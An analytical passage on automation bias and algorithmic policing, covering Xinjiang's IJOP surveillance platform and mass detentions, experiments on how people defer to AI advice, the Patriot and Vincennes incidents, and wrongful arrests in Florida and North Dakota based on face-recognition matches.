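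An order from nine days earlier may explain why reviewers released so few people. It concerned Xinjiang residents who had acquired foreign nationality or collected documents at Chinese embassies abroad. In the Xinjiang Party Committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017), the command ordered officials who could not rule out terrorism to place some of those inside China in "concentrated education and training" first and examine them there. Under that standard, an evaluator could justify detention by a lack of proof in the person's favour, without any evidence against them. The Aksu List includes a man whom officials sent to a camp because they could not eliminate their suspicion of him.

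### Software or policy

The app, the bulletins and former officials' accounts all indicate that people evaluated the flagged residents and decided what to do with them. Some accounts nonetheless attribute the detentions largely to the technology. Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group, writes that the tools allow the authorities to flag people "often without any human decision-maker involved", which may well be true of the flagging itself.

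The platform's output nevertheless carried great authority. Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government, told the Associated Press that officers heard that "computers cannot lie" and that the listed targets were "absolutely correct". In February 2018, the platform flagged Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist at a military hospital, for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss told her that she was a good person and that it must be a mistake. He then found her name in the IJOP and told her that she would end up in the camps. She was sent there after an officer made her sign a confession.

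That looks like automation bias, but fear would have produced the same behaviour. According to Human Rights Watch, the app scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, logs their location when they submit information, and lets supervisors monitor them. The authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal, and officials from ethnic minorities were in particular danger. Kang describes a young police officer who had forced many people into the camps before the system flagged him too. A civil servant, Liu Yuliang, went along with his arrest because he was too frightened to resist. An officer who thought a flag was nonsense still had a strong reason to act on it, since he could be ruined for wrongly clearing someone but apparently faced no penalty for wrongly detaining them.

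People who worked with the technology also had reason to know it was unreliable. Landasoft's engineers once rushed to fix a software bug that had wrongly classified hundreds of people as high-risk, so that police could release them. A former officer who checked camera matches against identity cards found that the cameras often misidentified people.

Arrest quotas are harder to reconcile with the idea that software drove the detentions. Six former officers and administrators told the Associated Press that Xinjiang officials had issued quotas. The official who spoke to Human Rights Watch said that, once every locality had a quota, officers arrested people more or less at random, including drunkards, people who argued in the street and people they considered lazy, and accused them of extremism. None of those arrests required the software to flag anyone. Where a quota fixes the number of arrests,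 a stricter flagging rule changes only who is arrested.

The same official said that from some point before mid-2019, evaluators rarely marked anyone as suspicious. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would visit him, ask whether he had been working in his fields for the past few days, and record that everything was fine when he said yes. Officials had too many missions to investigate properly and, by this account, were tired or had a bad conscience. The account comes from one anonymous witness. If it is correct, the platform kept sending missions, but the officers who received them went from detaining people to clearing them.

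China's president, Xi Jinping, began the "strike hard" campaign against terrorism in 2014, and repression escalated sharply after Chen Quanguo became the region's Party chief in August 2016, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026). Officials also wrote the rules, set the quotas and punished leniency. This evidence suggests that officials adopted a policy of mass detention first and then used software to carry it out.

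The software still affected who went to the camps and how quickly. No informant could have reported the length of Ms. T's calls to the second, and local police could hardly have assembled 24,412 names in a week by knocking on doors. Without the platform, officials would probably have detained different people, and perhaps fewer. The leaked records do not show what share of all detainees the platform first suggested, so nobody outside the government can estimate how many fewer.

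### The official account and the UN assessment

The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance technology to prevent and combat terrorism and crime, respects citizens' privacy and legal rights, and does not target any ethnicity. It denied large-scale human rights violations. Chinese authorities have claimed that their systems target terrorists "with precision". Xinjiang has suffered attacks, including a market bombing in Ürümqi in 2014, but government controls on information make it hard to establish how many there have been or who was responsible.

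The government's figures undermine the claim of precision. In a 2019 white paper, it reported arresting nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Officials in four prefectures sent more people than that to the camps in the week covered by Bulletin No. 14. The leaked list also undermines the claim of ethnic neutrality. About 80% of residents in the part of Aksu that it appears to cover are Uyghurs, so if officials had detained people regardless of ethnicity, about 400 of the 2,000 detainees should have belonged to other groups. Human Rights Watch is confident that all of them are Uyghur.

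The UN human rights office concluded in a 2022 assessment that serious human rights violations had occurred in Xinjiang and that some might be crimes against humanity (summarised in Asianet Newsable's *ETGE urges global action on China's 'coercive' system in Xinjiang*). Human Rights Watch describes the abuses as crimes against humanity without qualification.

### Evidence of current use

*Hardwired Repression*, a study by Kondi (2026) for the research organisation C4ADS, reports that the authorities wound down the most visible camps around 2019 and 2020 and moved towards a more dispersed system of forced labour. Hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remain in prison, and Human Rights Watch reported in August 2026 that mass surveillance and arbitrary detention continue.

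It is less certain whether police still use the IJOP itself. In September 2026, *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) used government and corporate records to trace surveillance supply chains in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It describes the IJOP in the present tense, but the sources it cites for the system mostly date from 2019. Its newer evidence concerns other projects, such as a vocational school in Yanqi county that signed a contract in October 2024 for 15 face-recognition terminals. These automatically send an alert with a photograph when a student breaks a curfew or enters a restricted area.

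The platform may also have become harder to distinguish from other state records. In 2018 and 2019, officials were using its data to vet applicants for police jobs, select people for poverty programmes and choose "politically reliable" Uyghurs for factory work elsewhere in China. According to a procurement document from January 2020, the state contractor behind the IJOP had built a system of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for about 281 million yuan (43 million dollars). Ningxia has a large Muslim population. Human Rights Watch could not find out how officials there were using the system.

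## Experiments on how people use a machine's suggestion

An officer in Xinjiang who detained everyone the platform flagged may have trusted the platform or feared his superiors, and the leaked records rarely show which. An experiment can separate trust from fear because the researchers know the right answer, decide who gets good or bad advice, and don't punish anyone for rejecting it.

### Relying too much or too little

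Automation bias, or excessive reliance on automated output, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong suggestion, as the lieutenant does if she sends soldiers to Sami's door. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. The lieutenant makes this error if an informant names a real courier whose score is 0.79 and she ignores the informant because the man isn't on her screen.

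Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject automated advice that is correct or more reliable than their own judgment. It often starts after they see the software make a mistake, even if it still outperforms them overall.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) applies the term "automation bias" only where the person could reasonably have obtained evidence against the suggestion, so a wrong decision is not always a biased one. The paper distinguishes a weak form, in which the person never checks that evidence, from a strong form, in which the person has seen it and follows the software anyway. If Sami's file contains a licence for his repair shop, the lieutenant shows the weak form by not opening it. She shows the strong form if she reads the licence and still approves him because she assumes the model must have detected something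 she can't see.

Jovchevski and colleagues recount two older experiments that show how large the effect can be. In a 1992 flight simulator experiment, three quarters of the pilots with an automated checklist followed its instruction to shut down the wrong engine during a fire, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. Only a quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. In a later study, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with simulated software. In simple cases, wrong advice increased errors of commission by 65.8% and errors of omission by 33.3%, compared with having no software. This was partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the bad advice, which is the weak form of the effect.

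### Why people stop checking

One explanation is that checking takes effort, which people tend to avoid when they already have an answer. To test this, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people in the United States review carbon-emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to correct it. The second group engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong figures. The lieutenant faces the same imbalance if she can approve a file with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it.

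Another explanation is that people trust the software too much, because of its reputation or because it has worked well for them before. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in 2002, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one before they had seen either at work. Seeing the aid make mistakes can reduce that trust. However, when the researchers explained why the aid might err, participants trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. An explanation on the lieutenant's screen could therefore make her more confident in a score without making the score more accurate.

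A reviewer who has all the evidence in front of her should do well if the problem is effort, because checking takes almost none, but she may still defer to the software if the problem is that she trusts it too much. Research by Skitka and colleagues suggests that each explanation holds under different conditions. People's belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether they followed bad advice when the contrary information was easy to see, but it mattered much less than vigilance and effort when they had to look for that information. Reviewers of suspicion scores usually have to look for it, because the evidence that would clear someone tends to be in another agency's files or not on file anywhere.

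A review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people with a single task, such as doctors reading scans. Researchers had long attributed the bias to divided attention, because they mostly studied pilots and other operators who had to watch several things at once. Busy people do check less, but relieving an officer of other duties would not necessarily remove the bias.

A second safeguard can also weaken the first by giving the people responsible for each a reason to check less carefully. The lieutenant may assume that engineers have validated the model, while the engineers assume that an officer will catch its mistakes.

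Kahn and colleagues report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Lyell and Coiera's review found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently highly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has to check 100 files at twenty minutes each to find a single mistake would spend more than 33 hours, and will probably stop looking long before then. If the software is erratic, she has a reason to continue because she keeps finding mistakes.

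A more accurate system can still be safer, even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one program is wrong about one file in 100 and its reviewer catches none of the errors, while another is wrong about 20 in 100 and its reviewer catches half. For every 100 files, the first reviewer misses one error and the second misses ten. But the finding undermines the assumption that a human check adds the same amount of protection to any system, since reviewers may catch the smallest share of errors when the software is most accurate.

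Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to check a machine's suggestions. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI support dropped by 6% after they had worked with it for three months. They caution that research on such effects is at an early stage.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

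Most of this research comes from aviation and medicine, but Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) used a military task and surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using a guide to the shapes of the wings and tail. They first did five practice rounds without a time limit and learned after each whether they were right. They then did ten test rounds, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden. In the five easier rounds they could still see enough to work out the answer, while in the harder ones one of the identifying features was completely hidden.

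In eight of the nine conditions, participants received advice after each answer and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied three things across these eight conditions: whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

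Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how this depended on a person's background in AI, which they measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

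The pattern fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears because the curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. It therefore measures how much people relied on the AI, not whether they relied on it too much. The top end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

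People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. People followed a human adviser more often than an AI when the adviser had completed testing, but they preferred the AI when the adviser was still in testing, perhaps because they expected even an unfinished algorithm to do better than a partly trained analyst.

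### Cadets compared with civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias by counting how often people abandoned their own answer for a wrong one, using only the easier rounds with an AI adviser.

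| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. About half of the advice was wrong, so the chance of following wrong advice is roughly twice as high. The last row gives that chance after adjusting for age, sex, practice score, and background and trust in AI. The plausible range is 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets. These figures are more relevant to a commander who wants to know how often a reviewer would fail to stop a mistaken suggestion.

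The results include rounds in which the person's first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed with it, so there was no correct answer to abandon. In the practice rounds, civilians were right 52% of the time and cadets 77%. Assuming each group did as well in the easier test rounds as in practice, wrong advice led civilians to abandon a correct answer about 35% of the time and cadets about 11%.

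The third row needs more caution. Only about half of the advice was correct, so the row, taken literally, implies that both groups rejected correct advice about nine times in ten. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were far more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. They write that they kept only rounds in which the AI's answer differed from the participant's, but the totals don't fit. With 702 civilians, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice of any kind, and the table has 1,592. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 524, and the table has 516. So the count seems to include rounds in which the AI's answer matched a correct first answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept her own would then count as having rejected its advice.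 The experiment therefore can't show that either group rejected good advice almost half the time, or that the cadets were as averse to algorithms as the civilians.

The difference in automation bias is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI. However, people in the combined sample with a stronger AI background were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice, which counts against AI exposure as an explanation.

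The cadets may simply have been better at the task. The civilians' practice score of 52% was close to chance, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own guess to an adviser's. However, the practice score did not predict who followed wrong advice, although five rounds measure skill only crudely. The groups also differed in other ways. All the cadets attended an American academy and 72% of them were men, whereas the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot, and the cadets answered in 2025.

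Cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was said to be, switching nearly twice as often for one described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing. The young civilians treated both alike. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' trust as well placed. Such trust is safe only if the label is accurate, however, and in the experiment the adviser labelled as extensively tested was wrong as often as the other, because the researchers had set its accuracy at random.

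Neither group switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst, so the experiment may partly have measured deference to any adviser. Other studies disagree on whether people defer more to an AI than to a human. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, bad medical advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. Klingbeil and colleagues had people decide whether to cooperate with a stranger whose past choices they had seen. Among those who judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when an AI recommended it. The same advice from a human expert made no significant difference.

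The experimental task differed greatly from the lieutenant's work. The participants were students looking at simplified aircraft, and their mistakes harmed no one. The cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit for completing the survey, regardless of how well they did. Each round had an answer that could be checked in the picture, whereas a suspicion score has no such answer. Participants also had to commit to an answer before they received the AI's, whereas the lieutenant sees the score first. Because the design gave people no chance to act when the AI made no suggestion, it could not measure errors of omission, such as overlooking the courier whose score was 0.79.

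### Professionals at work

Experienced reviewers might do better on their own cases than volunteers do on an unfamiliar task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, a 2025 review, found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. The review suggests that these workers had little incentive to check the advice properly. The studies of professionals doing familiar work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none.

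Money alone does not seem to fix that. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, and it had no consistent effect. Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance best, and sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts. An agency that staffs its review office with volunteers who like the software may therefore miss more errors.

Wrong suggestions can also badly mislead professionals. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped in this experiment, but a 1998 study of pilots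 found that the experienced ones were more prone to errors of omission.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower figure from an experiment with 28 pathologists. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. The paper therefore puts automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560).

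That 7% can't be compared with the radiologists' results, because it is a share of all the assessments, including those in which the AI was right or agreed with the pathologist. The cadets' 3.9% has the same kind of denominator. A parole experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), measures automation bias even more loosely, by how often people agree with the AI, including when its recommendations are good.

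Jovchevski and colleagues count the pathologists' 38 reversals as examples of the strong form, because the specialists had already reached the correct answer themselves. One could object that deferring was reasonable if the pathologists were unsure and the AI was usually right. The researchers reply that what matters is whether people's trust matches the system's real performance, however confident they feel. The counts partly support this reply. Pathologists crossed the cut-off to agree with the AI 67 times, but were right to do so only 43% of the time and would have done slightly better by never switching.

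Time pressure did not change the share of reversals, which stayed at about 7%, but when pathologists followed bad advice in a hurry, their estimates were further from the truth. Counting wrong decisions would not have revealed this. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the size of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability, so no single laboratory rate applies to every review office.

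### The Patriot and the Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and its crews shot both down, killing three airmen. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues write that in some of that war's friendly-fire incidents the Patriot was only in its semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the attack. Jovchevski and colleagues add that operators had noticed that some of the displays were wrong, which would make this the strong form of automation bias.

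In July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, the year before.

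The Vincennes is not a clear example of algorithm aversion. In the West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues say that the crew rejected the system's output, but *AI Safety and Automation Bias* says that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. Misreading a display under fire is different from deciding to distrust it. In both accounts, the crew made the wrong decision even though the correct information was available to them.

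The Navy's AEGIS has manual and automatic modes much like those of the Army's Patriot, but the two services used their systems differently. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, partly because ballistic missiles leave so little time to decide. Critics said the Patriot crews trained by rote and got little practice in judgment. The system's success in the 1991 Gulf War added to the crews' confidence. The Navy had several sailors work on each identification, and its training material warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might fail.

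Those choices made each failure more likely, but the incidents don't show which approach is safer, because they happened in different wars and three cases without a count of correct decisions can't give an error rate. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also attributed the Patriot incidents to a chain of human and machine failures, including problems with the displays and software.

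### Bias or orders

The Patriot crews trusted the system too much, but the Army had trained them to trust it. An individual's bias and an organisation's policy can lead to the same approvals, so a log of decisions may not show which was the cause. Suppose the army replaces the lieutenant with a more sceptical officer. If the lieutenant's own trust in the software was the problem, the new officer will reject more names. But if a colonel has ordered reviewers to approve everyone who scores above 0.80, the approvals will continue even if the reviewers are trained about automation bias.

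An organisation can have the same effect without a direct order. If it gives a reviewer too many files to check, Jovchevski and colleagues would not call her mistakes automation bias, because she never really had access to the contrary evidence. The fault then lies with whoever set the workload.

Penalties also affect whether people follow a suggestion, as they did for the officers in Xinjiang. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools could reliably predict behaviour but preferred to use them because this lowered their own professional risk. Judges may follow software they don't trust at all because they can cite its score to defend their decision, whereas they have to answer for releasing someone against its recommendation if that person commits a crime.

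The British Post Office's faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Kahn and colleagues present this as a notable case of automation bias, since officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were thieves than that the software was faulty. They also quote a researcher studying the scandal who blames a "gross failure of management". Both explanations can be true, because managers who believe that software is infallible can require everyone else to act on that belief.

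The aircraft experiments were designed so that no commander told the cadets to trust the AI and no cadet risked a career by disagreeing with it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that researchers could test the effect of such instructions in laboratory experiments with teams.

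## Face-recognition candidate lists and wrongful arrests

A detective who runs a face-recognition search starts with one picture, as did the cadets who identified aircraft. The cadets had only two possible answers, but the software may compare the detective's picture with tens of millions of faces. If the detective accepts a wrong suggestion, the wrong person may go to jail. The warrants, police notes and court filings from such cases show in unusual detail what officers knew when they acted.

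### From a photograph to a ranked list

A one-to-many search compares a picture of an unknown person, the probe image, with every face in a stored collection, the gallery. Detectives usually run these searches at a desk, though US immigration officers also have a face-scanning app on their phones. The steps are as follows, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed for Robert Dillon, a Florida man suing over his arrest:

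1. An officer submits the probe image, often a still from a surveillance camera.
2. The software finds the face, sometimes resizes or enhances the picture, and converts the facial features into a template, which is a mathematical code.
3. It compares this template with the template of every face in the gallery and calculates a similarity score for each pair.
4. It returns the faces with the highest scores as a candidate list, which may contain dozens or even hundreds of people.

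Unless the operator sets a minimum score, a face-recognition search always returns somebody, because some face in the gallery has to be the most similar to the probe image. If the culprit is not in the gallery, everyone on the candidate list is innocent. Even if he is in the gallery, at most one person on the list is the culprit, and he may be ranked far down the list.

The galleries can be very large. Police across Florida search FACESNXT, a system run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office. It holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driver's licence photos, and 221 agencies have access to it, according to WUSF's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. A search can therefore return a Floridian who has a driver's licence but has never had any dealings with the police.

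Licence photos and mugshots show the face from the front in good light, but a surveillance camera may catch someone from above, in shadow and half turned away. Such a picture contains less information about the face, so a stranger's photograph can more easily resemble it as closely as the culprit's does.

### What an "85% match" means

The similarity score measures how close two templates are, on a scale chosen by the software's maker. Some systems express it as a percentage and others as a number from 0 to 1,000. A score of 85% does not mean there is an 85% chance that the two pictures show the same person, just as Sami's 0.87 was not the probability that he was a courier. No one can compare an 85 from one program with a 93 from another without knowing how each program calculates its scores.

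The chance that a high-scoring person is the culprit depends heavily on how many faces the software searched. As an invented example, suppose that one in a million photographs of strangers would score 85 or more against a particular probe image. The culprit is in the gallery half the time, and his photograph, when it is there, scores 85 or more nine times in ten. The search would then find the culprit 45% of the time (0.5 × 0.9), and the average number of strangers scoring that high would grow with the size of the gallery.

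| Faces in the gallery | Strangers scoring 85 or more, on average | Precision at 85 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 82% |
| 1 million | 1 | 31% |
| 40 million | 40 | 1% |

A score that is strong evidence in the first row is almost worthless in the last, even though the software is the same. If *f* is the share of strangers who score that high and *N* is the size of the gallery, the expected number of false matches is *f* × *N*. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. When *f* is one in a million, that chance is about 63% for a gallery of a million faces and practically 100% for 40 million.

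A larger gallery is also more likely to include the culprit, which the table does not account for. But even if he were always among the 40 million, precision would rise to only about 2%. Considering only the top candidate raises precision more, because the culprit's photograph should usually score higher than a stranger's. But if he is in the gallery only half the time, the top candidate will be a stranger in at least half of all searches.

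Better software lowers the share of strangers who score highly, but an agency can offset that gain by searching more faces. If the share falls 40-fold while the gallery grows from one million faces to 40 million, the number of high-scoring strangers stays the same.

### Choosing a face from the list

A person then has to choose one of the candidates or reject them all. In the complaint, the ACLU cites an average error rate of about 30% for professional face examiners on simulated search tasks. That average is weak evidence about any particular police unit, but it suggests that trained reviewers let many mistakes through.

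Judging whether a candidate is the culprit from their pictures is hard because the software has already picked out the people who look most like the culprit. Two people chosen at random rarely look very similar, so a strong resemblance is normally evidence that two pictures show the same person. But a search of 40 million faces is likely to turn up a strong resemblance whether or not the culprit is among them. When a detective finds the two pictures strikingly alike, this mostly shows that the software can find similar faces, and is only weak evidence that the candidate is the culprit.

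The detective may not see the list, because an analyst often runs the search and passes on a single name, as happened in Jacksonville, Florida, in 2015. The search there produced a low-confidence match to Willie Allen Lynch, whom police suspected of selling fifty dollars' worth of crack cocaine. The analyst sent officers his photograph and criminal history and said he was the likely culprit. Lynch said the match was false, but he could not get enough information about the search to challenge it properly.

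### How a line-up repeats the match

Police often test a match by showing a witness the candidate's photograph among pictures of other people. In more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests the ACLU counts, a witness picked the wrong person from such a set of photographs.

A photo line-up shows the suspect among fillers, people whom police know to be innocent and choose because they resemble the suspect. The suspect is there because the software found that he resembles the culprit. He will therefore usually look more like the culprit than any filler does, and a witness who remembers the culprit will tend to choose him.

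The strength of an identification as evidence depends on how much more often witnesses pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one. Suppose, for illustration, that witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the line-up. If police suspected an innocent man because of an informant's tip, witnesses might pick him 10% of the time, and an identification would multiply the odds of guilt by six. If software chose him because he looked like the culprit, witnesses might pick him 50% of the time, and an identification would multiply the odds by only 1.2. A second identification would raise the multiplier to 36 in the first case and 1.44 in the second, so even two confident witnesses may add very little to the case against a suspect chosen by software.

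A good memory can even make a wrongful identification more likely. A witness who barely noticed the culprit picks more or less at random, but one who remembers him well will pick the lookalike, unless the memory is good enough to tell the two apart.

Line-ups misled witnesses long before face recognition, but the software can make them more misleading. Police have always put people in line-ups for fitting a description, such as "tall, with a beard", that the fillers fit too. The software selects people for details of the face that no witness could put into words and that the fillers are unlikely to share. According to the ACLU of Minnesota, Detroit police obtained warrants for Porcha Woodruff, Michael Oliver and Robert Williams using only a false match and a line-up based on it.

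### Robert Dillon

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. According to the complaint, the picture was low-resolution and showed the man's face turned and partly in shadow, and it was probably the one that a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office submitted to a face-recognition program. On 15 December the sergeant emailed the investigating officer, whose notes record "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers. The ACLU alleges that the email contained no warning that the match was only a lead and no information about the other candidates.

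The details of Dillon's case come from his own lawyers, although they quote the police notes and the warrant application at several points. They list a good deal of evidence that the officer had before the arrest:

- The restaurant's manager had told him that the man was a regular customer. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.
- Dillon said on the phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose.
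- The county's number-plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.
- Local police had no record of any contact with him.

The number-plate search would not have cleared Dillon by itself, since he could have come in someone else's car. The manager's statement is much harder to reconcile with his guilt. The officer could also have compared the scar with the footage, or asked McDonald's who had placed the order, since the man seems to have ordered online or with an app.

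Instead, a colleague showed the manager six photographs on 10 January 2024, and she wrote that she was "100% percent sure" about Dillon's. More than two months had passed, and she had been too busy that night to follow what the man said to the girl. Nobody showed the girl any photographs. In the warrant application, the officer described Dillon as the person the manager had picked and face recognition had also identified, as though these were separate findings. He left out the phone call, the number-plate search and the fact that the man was a regular.

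The case file contains no entries between 19 January and 31 July, when the officer requested the warrant, so haste can't explain those omissions. A judge signed the warrant the next day. A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August, and he spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest, although the complaint gives the figure as 69. Jacksonville Beach police responded that only the State Attorney's Office decides whether to go ahead with a warrant.

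### Jalil Richardson

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office has a better defence in the case of Jalil Richardson, because two witnesses had spent about half an hour with the real culprit. In April 2025, a man paid $30,000 for a stolen car in a supermarket car park. A face-recognition search for the seller returned Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, as an 85% match. The buyer and his brother separately picked Richardson out of a line-up.

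Richardson spent 86 days in jail, 33 in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026 because time sheets showed he had been at work in Charlotte, about 400 miles away, when the culprit sold the car. He says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

His employer's records and his address were the contrary evidence in this case. Police could have asked for the records before applying for a warrant, but nothing suggests they did, and Richardson says no one contacted him to ask whether he had been in Florida. If the police relied on the match, this was the weak form of automation bias, in which people don't look for evidence that would correct them. Dillon's case looks more like the strong form, since the officer had the contrary evidence and went ahead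 anyway.

Richardson's lawyer showed the time sheets to police, but neither police nor prosecutors accepted them at first, and Richardson was not freed at once, Atlanta Black Star's *'I Lost Everything'* (2026) reports. Action News Jax's *JSO* quotes the sheriff's office's fullest defence: one judge signed the warrant, and a second found probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, after a hearing at which Richardson had a lawyer and the buyer identified him again.

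These later steps added little evidence that was independent of the search. Richardson was in both witnesses' line-ups because the software had picked him. By the time the buyer saw him in court as the defendant, the buyer had already chosen his photograph. The half-hour the witnesses had spent with the seller would have helped them to recognise the seller, but also to pick out a man who looked like him.

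Richardson and his wife say the other men in the line-up looked nothing like him. If they are right, the line-up had a second, more ordinary fault, because the witnesses had no plausible alternative to him.

The sheriff's office has also misdescribed the score, calling it "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are" in Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*. This confuses the similarity between two images with the probability that they show the same person, which is the distinction an investigator most needs to make. The State Attorney's Office counted the 85% match as part of its probable cause.

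### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one of the fake cards through Clearview AI, a commercial face-recognition service. It returned a social-media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo police passed the result to Fargo police, and a detective there compared the bank's surveillance video with her social-media accounts and driver's licence and sought a warrant.

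Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, later said that his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched for the woman in the surveillance pictures, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. He explained that the person who uses a fake card may not be the person in its photograph. Even a perfect match between the card's photograph and Lipps would therefore have given no evidence about who had gone into the bank.

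Officers arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. Reports of her time in custody range from four to six months. She left jail in Fargo on 24 December, so she was held for 163 days. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that Lipps says she spent 108 of those days in Tennessee, which would leave 55 in North Dakota. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* points out that court records link part of the Tennessee time to probation violations in an unrelated matter, so the match may not account for all of it.

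Evidence pointing away from Lipps existed before her arrest. Her bank records showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and they later led to the dismissal of the case. Lipps alleges in her lawsuit that the woman in the video had a different face and build and lacked Lipps's neck tattoo. Nate Freed-Wessler of the ACLU told A&E that police also had the culprit's fingerprints and DNA.

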